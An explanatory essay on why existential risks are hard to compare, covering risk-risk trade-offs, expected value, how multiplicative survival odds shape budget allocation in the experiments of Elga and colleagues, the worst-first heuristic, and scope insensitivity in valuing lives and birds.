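# Why existential risks are hard to weigh against each other, and how emotion distorts the comparison

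## What it means to weigh one existential risk against another

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "existential risk" and defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page). The usual candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts.

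Efforts to reduce different existential risks compete for the same money and attention, and some measures against one risk raise another. Governments, charities and researchers therefore compare the risks, openly or not. The comparison draws on physics, biology and political science, and also on psychology, because people produce the estimates and react to them. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), is an early account of the psychological part and surveys known biases.

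### Extinction and the other permanent losses

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will not support life forever, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Second, some outcomes that leave people alive could be about as bad. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce a much smaller population to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves therefore uses early extinction as a benchmark, and counts an event as existential if it destroys a large fraction of the value that humanity's future could be expected to hold.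 She deliberately leaves "large fraction" vague, and thinks either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable reading.

Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence, even though they share a name. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over where civilisation goes. The paper is about AI, but its reason for treating extinction separately applies to any hazard. People live in many places under very different conditions, so a disaster that kills most of them does not automatically kill the rest. An argument for extinction therefore has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The probability of a nuclear war is different from the probability that a nuclear war ends humanity, and comparing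 the former with another hazard's chance of causing extinction is a mistake even when emotion plays no part.

### Two situations that force a comparison

Money spent on disease surveillance cannot also pay for telescopes that look for asteroids, so a committee that funds one of them has ranked the two, even if nobody mentioned a ranking. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) gives this opportunity cost as one reason to consider risks together. The other reason it gives is that a measure against one risk may increase another.

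That second situation is usually called a risk-risk trade-off, and the standard treatment is *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener 1995), a collection of case studies on health and the environment. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) calls the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the danger that it creates the "countervailing risk". When someone takes aspirin, the headache is the target risk and a possible upset stomach is the countervailing risk. Car airbags are a more instructive case because there are counts of the deaths they prevented and caused. According to US government figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers by 1997, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both saved more people than they killed, but the margin was much smaller for passenger-side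 airbags, and the people they killed were children. Weakening the airbags would spare some children but let some adults die, whereas a "smart" airbag could save more of both. Wiener calls the smart airbag a "risk-superior" change, and the possibility of such changes is a reason to look for a better design before accepting a trade-off.

Reducing one catastrophic risk can also increase another. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, but a programme to use them could also raise the risk of nuclear war, as Baum (2019) points out in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, Baum adds that nuclear power can slow climate change but make nuclear war more likely, and that a world government might improve cooperation or turn repressive. By his test, an action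 helps in such cases only if it lowers one risk by more than it raises the other.

Wiener draws a similar conclusion for ordinary regulation, and rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as rules. He explains that institutions get the balance wrong even when their staff mean well, because responsibility for risks is split among many bodies, and a body in charge of one risk has little reason to count the harm it causes in areas that others oversee. However, he suspects that some claims about side effects are exaggerated, and he is nearly certain that risk regulation in the preceding three decades had done more good than harm overall.

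### What a comparison needs

A proper comparison depends on how likely each catastrophe is, how much it would destroy, how far the available action changes the odds, and how the risks affect one another. The standard way to combine these factors is expected value, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

An everyday bet shows the arithmetic. Yudkowsky describes an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. Its expected value is

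0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $9.80 − $20 = −$10.20.

The investor loses about ten dollars a round on average, even though nearly every round brings a gain. Someone who plays ten rounds has roughly an 82% chance of never seeing the loss, and will probably think it's a good investment.

The same calculation works for a trade-off between catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure cuts the chance of catastrophe A this century from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but raises the chance of catastrophe B from 5 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000. If A and B would destroy equally much, the measure does harm, because it adds twice as much risk as it removes. If B would destroy half as much as A, the measure breaks even. (This ignores the tiny chance that both happen, which the exact survival formula includes.) Whether the measure helps depends on how much it changes each probability and how much each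 catastrophe would destroy, not on which catastrophe was more likely to begin with.

Measuring that movement requires a baseline. Wiener gives the example of a worker who clears asbestos out of a building. The clean-up adds to the worker's danger only to the extent that it is more dangerous than the job he or she would otherwise have had. Likewise, the benefit of a new safeguard against an existential risk is only the protection that existing safeguards would not have provided.

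Interactions between risks are easy to leave out because specialists usually estimate one hazard at a time. In the invented example, the interaction is the rise in B, which an analyst who studied only A would miss. Risks can also interact without any measure linking them, as when one disaster weakens the institutions that would have dealt with the next.

People disagree about how much would be lost in a catastrophe, and no measurement will settle the disagreement. Greaves notes that extinction looks enormously bad if the value of an outcome is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. The implications are less clear if what matters most is how events affect particular people, and extinction may not be bad at all if preventing suffering takes strong priority. Knutsson, who doubts that positive value exists, would generally support measures against extinction only if they do not also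 increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. So two people can agree on the probabilities, reason well, and still rank the risks in opposite orders. A strange-looking ranking is weak evidence of emotional distortion unless we know what the person values.

### Emotion as a shortcut

Psychologists who study risk often work with affect, a narrower notion than emotion in general. *The affect heuristic* defines it as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a thing evokes, which a person may or may not consciously notice. The feeling comes quickly and without effort, as it does when someone reads the word "treasure" or the word "hate". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and people use the affect heuristic when they consult this feeling instead of working out an answer. *Risk Perception and Affect* contrasts such "risk as feelings" with "risk as analysis", which is slower and relies on logic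 and scientific deliberation.

People seem to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from one overall feeling about it. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment by Finucane and colleagues, which Yudkowsky reports. They gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. The information about one had no logical bearing on the other, but people who learned that the benefits were larger judged the risks smaller, and people who learned that the risks were larger judged the benefits smaller. Time pressure strengthened the pattern, as one would expect if people rely on feeling when they don't have time to think.

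Lack of information seems to have a similar effect. Yudkowsky cites work by Ganzach on financial analysts, who judged unfamiliar stocks to be either good all round (high return, low risk) or bad all round. With familiar stocks, they expected riskier ones to return more, as economic theory predicts. Yudkowsky infers that people will judge future technologies the way the analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, since nobody knows much about those technologies yet. The inference is reasonable, but these experiments concerned investments and existing technologies, and none asked people to compare existential risks.

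Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that feelings at the moment of decision influence the choice, and that these feelings often diverge from the person's own considered assessment of the risk. This differs from the affect heuristic, in which feeling shapes the estimate of the risk. BehavioralEconomics.com's entry *Risk as feelings* illustrates the difference with severe anxiety about flying, which can lead people away from the choice they would themselves consider best. An anxious passenger may estimate the risk accurately and still stay at home. Better figures might correct a bad estimate, but they would do little to help someone who already believes the right figure and acts against it.

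Feeling is not an error in itself. Expected value tells people how to combine losses they care about, but it cannot make them care. Wiener thought that good policy needed moral outrage as well as careful analysis. A lack of feeling does not guarantee accuracy either. Yudkowsky remarks, in what he says is only an anecdotal observation, that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will discuss the extinction of humanity, their child included, with perfect calm. Feeling distorts the comparison when it replaces one of the four inputs and does not vary with it, so that a tenfold change in the probability or the loss leaves the reaction unchanged.

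### Why extinction is hard to judge

People learn about most dangers from experience, but nobody has experienced human extinction. Yudkowsky's closest analogy is research on flood plains, which found that residents treated the worst recent flood as a ceiling on what could happen. Where dams and levees had stopped the small floods, people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then did so much more damage that the average yearly damage rose. He reasons from this that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened to humanity. The nearest known event may be the Toba eruption of around 73,000 BCE, which some genetic evidence suggests left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing and nobody remembers it. People could only ever look back on a history without human extinction, so the fact that it hasn't happened yet is little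 reassurance.

Extinction forecasters also lack feedback, which is one of the few things that experimenters have found to improve estimates. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Alpert and Raiffa asked people factual questions and had them give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers. The truth fell outside those ranges 34% of the time instead of 2%. After the experimenters scored the answers, showed people their results and explained the problem at length, the figure dropped to 19%, still far above 2%. Nobody can score extinction forecasts this way. Survival is weak evidence about whether a forecast was accurate, since we would probably survive even if the true risk were one in ten, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check. Bostrom notes that only a fool would bet on human extinction in a betting market, because the bet could never pay out.

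Catastrophes that leave survivors avoid only part of this problem. The survivors of a collapse or a totalitarian takeover would know that something terrible had happened, but not whether it was permanent and therefore existential. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has made itself impossible to remove. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it.

Estimates of existential risk therefore rest unusually heavily on argument, though some more than others. GCRI's summary describes asteroid impact as perhaps the best quantified of the global catastrophic risks, with much of the remaining uncertainty about how an impact would affect people. The risk of war is harder to quantify because it depends on politics. Where no direct record exists, the best available method is probably to break the argument into steps and test the ones that can be tested,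 which gives researchers some feedback on the steps but none on the argument as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki trace a path in this way from an initial failure, through its spread and the failure of safeguards, to the loss of any chance of recovery. They insist that evidence for one step does not carry over to the others.

Higher stakes do not make people reason better either. Yudkowsky notes that paying participants in these experiments often fails to remove a bias, and cites a study in China that offered the equivalent of three months' salary. People make these mistakes because they do not know how to do better, and telling them that humanity's survival depends on the answer would not teach them how.

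When Yudkowsky wrote, there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, and he said there should be one. He extrapolated from general cognitive psychology instead. He also warned readers against using this evidence to attack opponents. Finding a bias in someone's reasoning does not show how large the risk is. Estimating the annual probability of an asteroid strike, for example, requires studying astronomy and the historical record. He advised anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error to find the factual mistake first.

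## How several risks combine, and how people divide a budget among them

Humanity gets through a set of existential risks only if it gets through every one of them. When the risks are independent, meaning that escaping one catastrophe does not change the odds of escaping another, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances:

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Total existential risk is 1 − S, where S is the chance of surviving every risk. If there are three independent risks, each with a 90% chance of survival, then S = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, and the total risk is 27.1%. Adding the three 10% risks would give 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts cases with two or three catastrophes more than once.

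The chance of surviving every risk falls quickly as the number of risks grows. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) starts from near-complete ignorance, treating every survival chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each threat. Before any further evidence, the chance of surviving N threats is then one half to the power of N, which is one in eight for three threats and about one in a thousand for ten. This is not a forecast, because we know more than that about some threats, such as asteroids.

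Multiplication also means that a small improvement against one risk can raise overall survival more than a large improvement against another. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%, which leave a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% increases that chance to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2% (4% × 80%). Progress against one catastrophe helps only if humanity also survives the other, which has a 40% chance in the first case and a 4% chance in the second.

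### The best way to divide a budget

Elga and colleagues turn this into a general problem. A decision-maker has a budget T to divide among n independent risks, and spending vᵢ on risk i raises the chance of surviving it in a straight line:

chance of surviving risk i = sᵢ + aᵢ × vᵢ

Here sᵢ is the baseline survival probability and aᵢ is the addressability, the gain in survival probability per unit of money. The budget is too small to eliminate any single risk. The aim is to maximize the product of all the survival probabilities.

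The solution depends on the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call the "complacency" of a risk and which we can write as cᵢ. A high ratio means that humanity will probably survive the risk anyway, or that money does little about it. A short piece of algebra shows why the ratio is what matters. Since sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ equals aᵢ(cᵢ + vᵢ), the overall survival chance is

(a₁ × … × aₙ) × (c₁ + v₁) × … × (cₙ + vₙ).

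Spending cannot change the a's, so the decision-maker only needs to maximise the product of the bracketed terms containing v. Those terms always add up to the same total (all the ratios plus the budget), and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are as equal as possible. The money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Once that risk's term equals the next lowest, the two risks should share the money, and so on until the budget runs out.

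As a formula, order the risks from the lowest ratio to the highest and suppose that k of them receive money. Each of those k risks gets

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ),

where c̄ is the average ratio of the k risks, and the others get nothing. The right k is the largest number for which the k-th risk still gets a positive amount. In other words, the funded risks start from equal shares, and each then gains or loses according to how far its ratio lies below or above the average.

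In an invented case with a budget of 1, risks A, B and C have baseline survival chances of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, and addressabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing survival chance by addressability gives ratios of 1, 1.5 and 8. Funding all three would require giving C a negative amount (1/3 + 3.5 − 8), so C gets nothing. For the two remaining risks (k = 2), the average ratio is 1.25, so A gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and B gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

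| Division of the budget (A/B/C) | Survive A | Survive B | Survive C | Survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 30% | 45% | 80% | 10.8% |
| Everything on B | 30% | 75% | 80% | 18.0% |
| Even split | 40% | 55% | 83.3% | 18.3% |
| Everything on A | 60% | 45% | 80% | 21.6% |
| 75/25/0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 22.1% |

Most of the gain over an even split comes from taking money away from C. The exact division between A and B matters much less, since putting everything on A is only half a point worse than the best split.

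A and B end up with the same survival chance only because they are equally addressable. In general, the best division equalizes the ratios, not the survival chances. A low chance of survival is also not enough to justify funding work on a risk. Suppose humanity had a 20% chance of surviving some risk D, and spending the whole budget on it would add only 2 points. Its ratio would be 10, so it would rank behind even C, which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving.

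### What people do with the money

Elga and colleagues ran two online experiments to test how closely people follow this rule. Participants played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent disasters. In the first experiment, they saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability, and tried to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. The researchers generated 120 tasks whose best divisions covered the full range of possible splits, and gave each participant six. The results come from the 2,072 people who passed an attention check, 783 of them in the first experiment.

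Participants divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The participants' divisions averaged 1.03, while the best divisions averaged 0.83. Elga and colleagues connect this with "naive diversification", the habit of spreading money about equally across the available options, which Benartzi and Thaler (2001) studied in retirement saving plans. Some of the evenness may come from averaging, because the researchers describe the pattern using mean allocations. If half the participants gave everything to A and half gave everything to B, the average would be a 50/50 split that nobody chose.

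The other error was in how participants used the two numbers they had for each risk. They rightly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but they gave too little to the risks with the lowest baseline chance of survival and too much to most of the others.

To describe this behaviour, the researchers fitted a simple heuristic model in which baseline survival and addressability count separately. Each risk gets a score

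wᵢ = −βₛ × (sᵢ ÷ sum of all s) + βₐ × (aᵢ ÷ sum of all a),

and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into shares of the budget. The weights βₛ and βₐ show how strongly people respond to baseline survival and to addressability. The values that best fitted the participants were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for addressability. To imitate the best divisions, the model needed 3.63 and 2.98. Participants therefore gave addressability about 80% of the weight it needed and baseline survival about 27%. Careless answers would lower both weights, so the large gap between them is better evidence of a specific mistake than the evenness is.

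The heuristic model correlated more closely with participants' average allocations than the optimal model did (0.84 against 0.74). The researchers could fit the heuristic's two weights to the data, while the optimal model had none to adjust, but the heuristic still did better after a correction for this advantage. However, with different weights, the heuristic also reproduces the optimal divisions quite well (a correlation of 0.87). We can therefore infer from the fit what participants underweighted, but not how they reasoned.

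Applied to the invented case above, the fitted heuristic divides the budget roughly 44/40/16, which gives humanity a 20.1% chance of survival. That is better than the 18.3% from an even split, but two percentage points below the best available split.

Participants may have misunderstood the goal and tried to maximise the sum of the survival chances. Someone with that goal should put the whole budget into the most addressable risk, but the researchers found that participants' choices did not fit this rule either.

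### Two ways of presenting the numbers that did not help

Participants might also have understood the problem but found the ratio hard to calculate. The second experiment tested this with the same 120 tasks and new participants. One group of 797 read about the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. With a budget of 1, this factor equals 1 + aᵢ/sᵢ, so participants could rank the risks correctly by comparing the factors, without doing any division.

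Neither version brought allocations closer to the optimal model. Their correlation with it was 0.52 in both groups, lower than before, and they still correlated strongly with the allocations from the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90). The fitted weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40, even though the new wording drew attention to survival. The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the attention trial, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

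The paper's comparison of average allocations across conditions is less informative than it looks. The researchers found no difference (t = 0.00, p = 1.00), but three shares of a budget always add up to 1, so the average share is one third in every condition, however people divide the budget. The researchers also ran a regression that accounts for this constraint and found no significant effect of wording. That result, the high correlations and the poorer match with the optimal model are better evidence that the new wording failed.

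Elga and colleagues conclude that the usual way of presenting the options is part of the problem. Comparing price per ounce works well for groceries, but comparing projects by risk reduction per dollar can mislead people when the risks combine multiplicatively. They suggest showing decision-makers several complete divisions of the budget, each labelled with its effect on total existential risk. They also see value in going beyond general training in expected value and teaching decision-makers how to compare projects. Neither experiment tested these suggestions, although earlier experiments on a similar problem offer some evidence on whether showing complete divisions would help.

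### When people favour the worst risk

In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2023) studied people who needed two independent events to happen, one less likely than the other, and could improve the chance of either. Suppose the chances are 20% and 40%, so the chance of both happening is 8%. Raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would bring it to 14%, so the two improvements are equally good. Across nine experiments with 3,653 participants, people usually preferred to improve the chance of the less likely event. These earlier results seem at first to contradict the finding that people give too little to the risks they are least likely to survive.

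In one experiment, participants could raise their chance of a small cash bonus by typing "ab" on a keyboard a set number of times. They agreed to do so 59% of the time when it improved the less likely event and 49% of the time when it improved the more likely one, although the effort and the benefit were the same. In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues made improving the more likely event more valuable, and participants were still 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to work for it. When people had to accept one of two equally damaging reductions, 59% reduced the chance of the more likely event, protecting the less likely one. The preference was strongest in a small sample of 67 managers, who read about a self-driving car project that needed both its sensors and its navigation software to be ready on time. Of these managers, 87% chose to improve the part less likely to be ready.

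Lewis and colleagues attribute this to negativity bias, the tendency for bad things to influence people more than neutral or good ones. People comparing the obstacles notice which is worst, feel most strongly about it, and overestimate how much fixing it would help. The experiments cannot separate the effect of feeling from the effect of misjudgement.

One reason participants in Elga's experiments gave the worst risks too little may be that the right choice was different. Lewis and colleagues mostly offered improvements with equal ratios of survival to addressability (20/15 and 40/30 in the example), so any preference for the less likely event was a mistake. In Elga's tasks the ratios differed, and the best division often gave far more to one risk than to another. A person with the same moderate preference for the worst risk would favor it too much in Lewis's tasks and too little in Elga's.

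That cannot be the whole answer, though. Applied to the 20% and 40% example, the heuristic that Elga and colleagues fitted gives about 62% of the money to the more likely event, the opposite of what Lewis's participants preferred. The two groups must have responded to the numbers differently, most likely because the choices took different forms. Elga's participants could split their money and often seem to have done so, whereas Lewis's participants either made a particular improvement or didn't. A wish for balance might even have opposite effects in the two tasks, since splitting the money evenly underfunds the worst risk, while evening out the chances favours it.

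Attention may matter too. The people whom Lewis and colleagues excluded for inattention or misunderstanding often preferred the more likely event, apparently because the improvement offered for it was a larger number. If many of Elga's participants did the same, that would help explain why they gave addressability so much weight, although Elga and colleagues also screened for attention. The difference between preventing disasters and achieving success is a less promising explanation, because Elga's second experiment described the chances of avoiding disaster and found much the same pattern. To test the role of the format directly, researchers could give the same people the same pair of risks twice, once with a budget to split and once with a single improvement to choose.

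Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers may neglect threats that look less severe but are easier to reduce, while Elga's results suggest that policymakers may neglect the most severe ones. A foundation dividing a grant budget faces a task like Elga's, and an agency choosing its next project faces one more like Lewis's. Advice to give more to the worst risk could therefore help the foundation but lead the agency to choose worse.

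Two of Lewis's experiments bear on the suggestion to show people complete divisions of a budget. In one, the researchers told participants exactly how much each improvement would raise the overall chance of success, and the preference for improving the less likely event shrank to about 5 percentage points. In the other, 840 people faced choices with the same underlying numbers in one of two forms. When asked which event to improve, 64% chose the less likely one, but the share fell to 50%, eliminating the bias, when people chose between two complete lotteries with the improvements already built in. This suggests that a label with the total risk would do little good if people still had to compare individual projects, and that they should choose between complete plans instead. However, both experiments used small cash prizes and two events, so they support the proposal only indirectly.

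### When all the risks are small

The survival chances in these experiments were often very low. In one example from the paper, the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of surviving all three without any spending is less than one in a thousand. When Elga posted a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Vasco objected that real near-term risks of human extinction are each very small, so the combined risk is almost equal to their sum.

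With two risks of 10% and 1%, for instance, the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1%. Cutting the 10% risk by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to survival, and cutting the 1% risk by one point adds 0.90. If the 10% risk could be cut by only 0.9 points, that would add 0.89 points to survival, and removing the 1% risk would be the better choice. When every survival chance is close to 1, the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ is close to 1/aᵢ, so addressability alone determines which risk should come first.

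Elga agreed that the counterintuitive effect makes very little difference when all risks are close to zero, and noted that Toby Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. He calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement against the larger risk is worth 10% more than the same improvement against the smaller one. If the first chance is 80% instead, it is worth about 24% more. He concluded that the difference is modest when all the survival chances are above 90%.

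How much this matters depends on how large we think the largest risk is. Ord gives personal estimates for the next hundred years, but warns in a passage quoted by *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that they show only the right order of magnitude, which is precise enough for this purpose. If every risk is below 10%, baseline survival can't change the relative value of two equal percentage-point cuts in risk by more than about 11%, and uncertainty about how much a project would achieve is usually far larger than that. But if someone puts a single risk at 50%, a one-point cut in that risk is worth nearly twice as much as a one-point cut in a 1% risk.

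The objection does not justify splitting a budget evenly. Suppose the same money could cut one small risk by 0.30 percentage points, another by 0.10, or a third by 0.05. Spending everything on the first removes 0.30 points, while an even split removes 0.15. If returns are linear, concentrating the money matters even more when the risks are small. Small risks also make the task easier in one respect, because the number participants mostly ignored no longer matters much, and they responded fairly well to addressability.

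People also misjudge smaller risks when they play for real money, according to *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*. In each of 100 rounds, participants faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction", which meant losing their accumulated bonus and any chance to earn more. The chances of surviving each round multiply here too, so a player who faced a constant 5% risk and did nothing about it would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting all 100 rounds. Every £0.02 invested halved the risk in the current round, so the first payment removed 1.25 percentage points from the smallest risk and 5 from the largest. Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. They were choosing between keeping money and buying safety, not between two catastrophes, but they too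 responded too little to the size of a risk.

An improvement against one risk counts only if humanity survives the others, so a high level of risk elsewhere makes every improvement less valuable. Harris's *Summary* describes a related argument by David Thorstad that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. This is compatible with giving priority to the risks humanity is least likely to survive. The chance of surviving each risk affects which project is best, but the other risks limit how much even that project achieves. In the example with survival chances of 4% and 40%, the better project still leaves humanity with only a 3.6% chance of surviving.

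### How far the results carry over

Elga's experiments tested members of the American public, and the researchers want to repeat them with policymakers before making stronger recommendations. Lewis's results from 67 managers suggest that professional experience does not remove this kind of bias, but the managers answered a hypothetical question about cars and had no stake in the outcome.

The assumption of linear returns matters more. In the experiments, the last million dollars spent on a risk achieved as much as the first. Elga and colleagues call this unrealistic for most real problems, where the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first and later spending achieves less. Diminishing returns are a good reason to spread money around, so an even split may be a much smaller mistake in real life than it was in the experiments. Participants may have brought a sensible habit from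 ordinary life into a task where it did not apply. The best division can still be calculated when returns diminish, but it depends on how fast they diminish, and nobody knows that precisely for most existential risks.

Real risks are also often not independent. If two catastrophes each have a 50% chance of happening and are unrelated, humanity has a 25% chance of escaping both. If both would follow from the same war and from nothing else, that chance is 50%, and preventing the war would prevent both. The formula leaves out that benefit, and it also fails when one catastrophe would make another more likely. It also treats all catastrophes as equally final, which suits extinction better than it suits outcomes that would leave part of humanity's potential intact. For those, the calculation has to return to expected value and include how much each catastrophe would destroy.

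The disasters in Elga's tasks were abstract and differed in little besides their probabilities and how far money could reduce them. Participants had no particular reason to dread one more than another, but they still divided the money badly. At least part of the difficulty in comparing existential risks therefore comes from the arithmetic, and would remain even if people felt the same about every risk.

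## Why concern does not keep pace with the size of a catastrophe

Migratory birds in the American Southwest sometimes land on ponds of waste oil and die. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey in which shoppers at two Atlanta malls were asked how much more their households would pay each year, through higher prices, for wire nets to cover the ponds. Some shoppers read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

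As a problem gets larger, people's concern about it and the value they place on solving it grow far less than proportionally. Economists and psychologists call this scope insensitivity. When people compare existential risks, it can distort their sense of how much each catastrophe would destroy.

The three averages make the bird result look clearer than it is. The researchers discarded 29% of all responses, mostly because people had not given a number, which left about 285 answers per group. The answers varied so widely that groups of this size could have hidden a modest difference. Desvousges and colleagues fitted two statistical models. The one that matched the data better showed no significant difference between the groups. The other predicted an average of $117 for 200,000 birds and about $75 for the smaller numbers, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, but even that is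 only about one and a half times as much money for a hundred times as many birds.

Some shoppers may also have had good reasons for ignoring the number. The questionnaires described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the 8.5 million waterfowl that use the migration route. Someone who cares about the population's survival rather than individual birds could reasonably treat all three as minor. In early trials, many people estimated what the nets would cost instead of what the birds were worth to them. The researchers added a reminder to the final questionnaire, but anyone who overlooked it would have had no reason to answer differently for a larger number of deaths, because the nets were the same in every version.

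### Why the number may not register

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue that such dollar figures express attitudes rather than prices. When people value a set of similar things, they often think of a typical member, have a feeling about it, and translate the feeling into dollars. On this account, a shopper pictures the same single bird coated in oil whether 2,000 birds are dying or 200,000.

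Some of the evidence comes from a study by Kahneman and Ritov of 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco. They wrote brief descriptions of 37 public problems, each with a proposed remedy. Each visitor judged some of the problems on one of four scales: willingness to pay, political support, the problem's importance, or the satisfaction that a contribution would bring. The problems ranked in much the same order on all four scales, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, so willingness to pay seems to measure roughly the same thing as a rating of importance. That alone does not show that people ignore size, because someone who weighed each problem carefully would also offer more for the important ones.

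A second set of experiments, about punitive damages, shows that a number can change a judgement without changing the feeling behind it. Participants were equally outraged by a company's behaviour whether the harm was mild or severe, but they wanted to punish the company more when the harm was severe. The company's size changed the damages they awarded, but not their outrage or how severely they wanted to punish it. So whether people use a number may depend on whether the question calls for it.

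Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, offer a different explanation. One more candle brightens a dark room a great deal but hardly changes a room that already has a hundred. They propose that people respond to deaths in the same way, so that each further death adds less to the reaction than the one before. The usual formula is

perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^β,

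where k is a constant and β is less than 1. In an earlier study that they report, Summers and colleagues estimated β at 0.32 for deaths in wars. With that exponent, a war that kills ten times as many people seems only about twice as large. When Summers and colleagues gave the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose to 0.99, which is almost exact proportion. People can evidently respond to the size of a death toll if it reaches them in the right form.

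Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested the idea on 54 undergraduates, who played officials in a small country. Two programmes would each provide clean water that saved 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each refugee programme separately with a roads programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 (favouring the alternative) to 6 (favouring the refugees). On average, they leaned towards the refugee programme for the small camp (0.45) and slightly away from the one for the large camp (−0.20). At the end, just after nearly all of them had confirmed that both programmes would save the same number of people, they were asked directly which camp it was better to save lives in. The small camp was preferred by 44% and the large camp by 14%, while 42% had no preference.

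Few students seem to have favoured the small camp because riots or reinfection might make a large camp a worse place to hand out scarce water. Only one mentioned riots, and of the seven who mentioned contagion, several gave it as a reason to help the large camp. A better objection is that the programmes differed in the share of people they would save, which was 41% of the small camp and under 2% of the large one. A follow-up with 162 students made the shares even more prominent. For example, a water-purification plane would raise the supply from 5% to 50% of what patients needed in a small camp, or from 5% to 7% in a large one, and would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in either. The students again judged the aid more beneficial in the small camp. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats this attention to proportions as a separate pattern, and reports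 that concern sometimes falls as the number of victims grows, instead of levelling off. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still holds that people value a life less when it is one of many at risk.

We can check the diminishing-response explanation against the bird offers. With an exponent of 0.32, a hundred times as many deaths should produce a reaction about 4.4 times as strong, so shoppers' offers should have risen from $80 for 2,000 birds to about $350 for 200,000. They rose only to $88, which implies an exponent of about 0.02. A response that flat looks more like no reaction to the number at all, as the single-picture explanation predicts, than like a fading reaction to each extra death. However, the exponent for birds could be lower than the exponent for people.

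Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) suggest that people use the quantity when they value something by calculation, but mostly register whether it is there when they value it by feeling. In one experiment, they asked people for donations to save either one panda or four. When dots stood for the pandas, people offered more for four than for one. When the researchers used appealing pictures instead, the number made little difference. Vivid presentation may therefore get people to care while making them less responsive to how many victims there are.

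Bateman and colleagues (2007), writing about how people value simple gambles, describe a principle that connects these explanations. A number affects a judgement only to the extent that people can form a good or bad impression of it, and comparing it with another number makes that easier. For example, 200,000 birds means little to someone who doesn't know whether that is a lot.

### The dispute over the surveys

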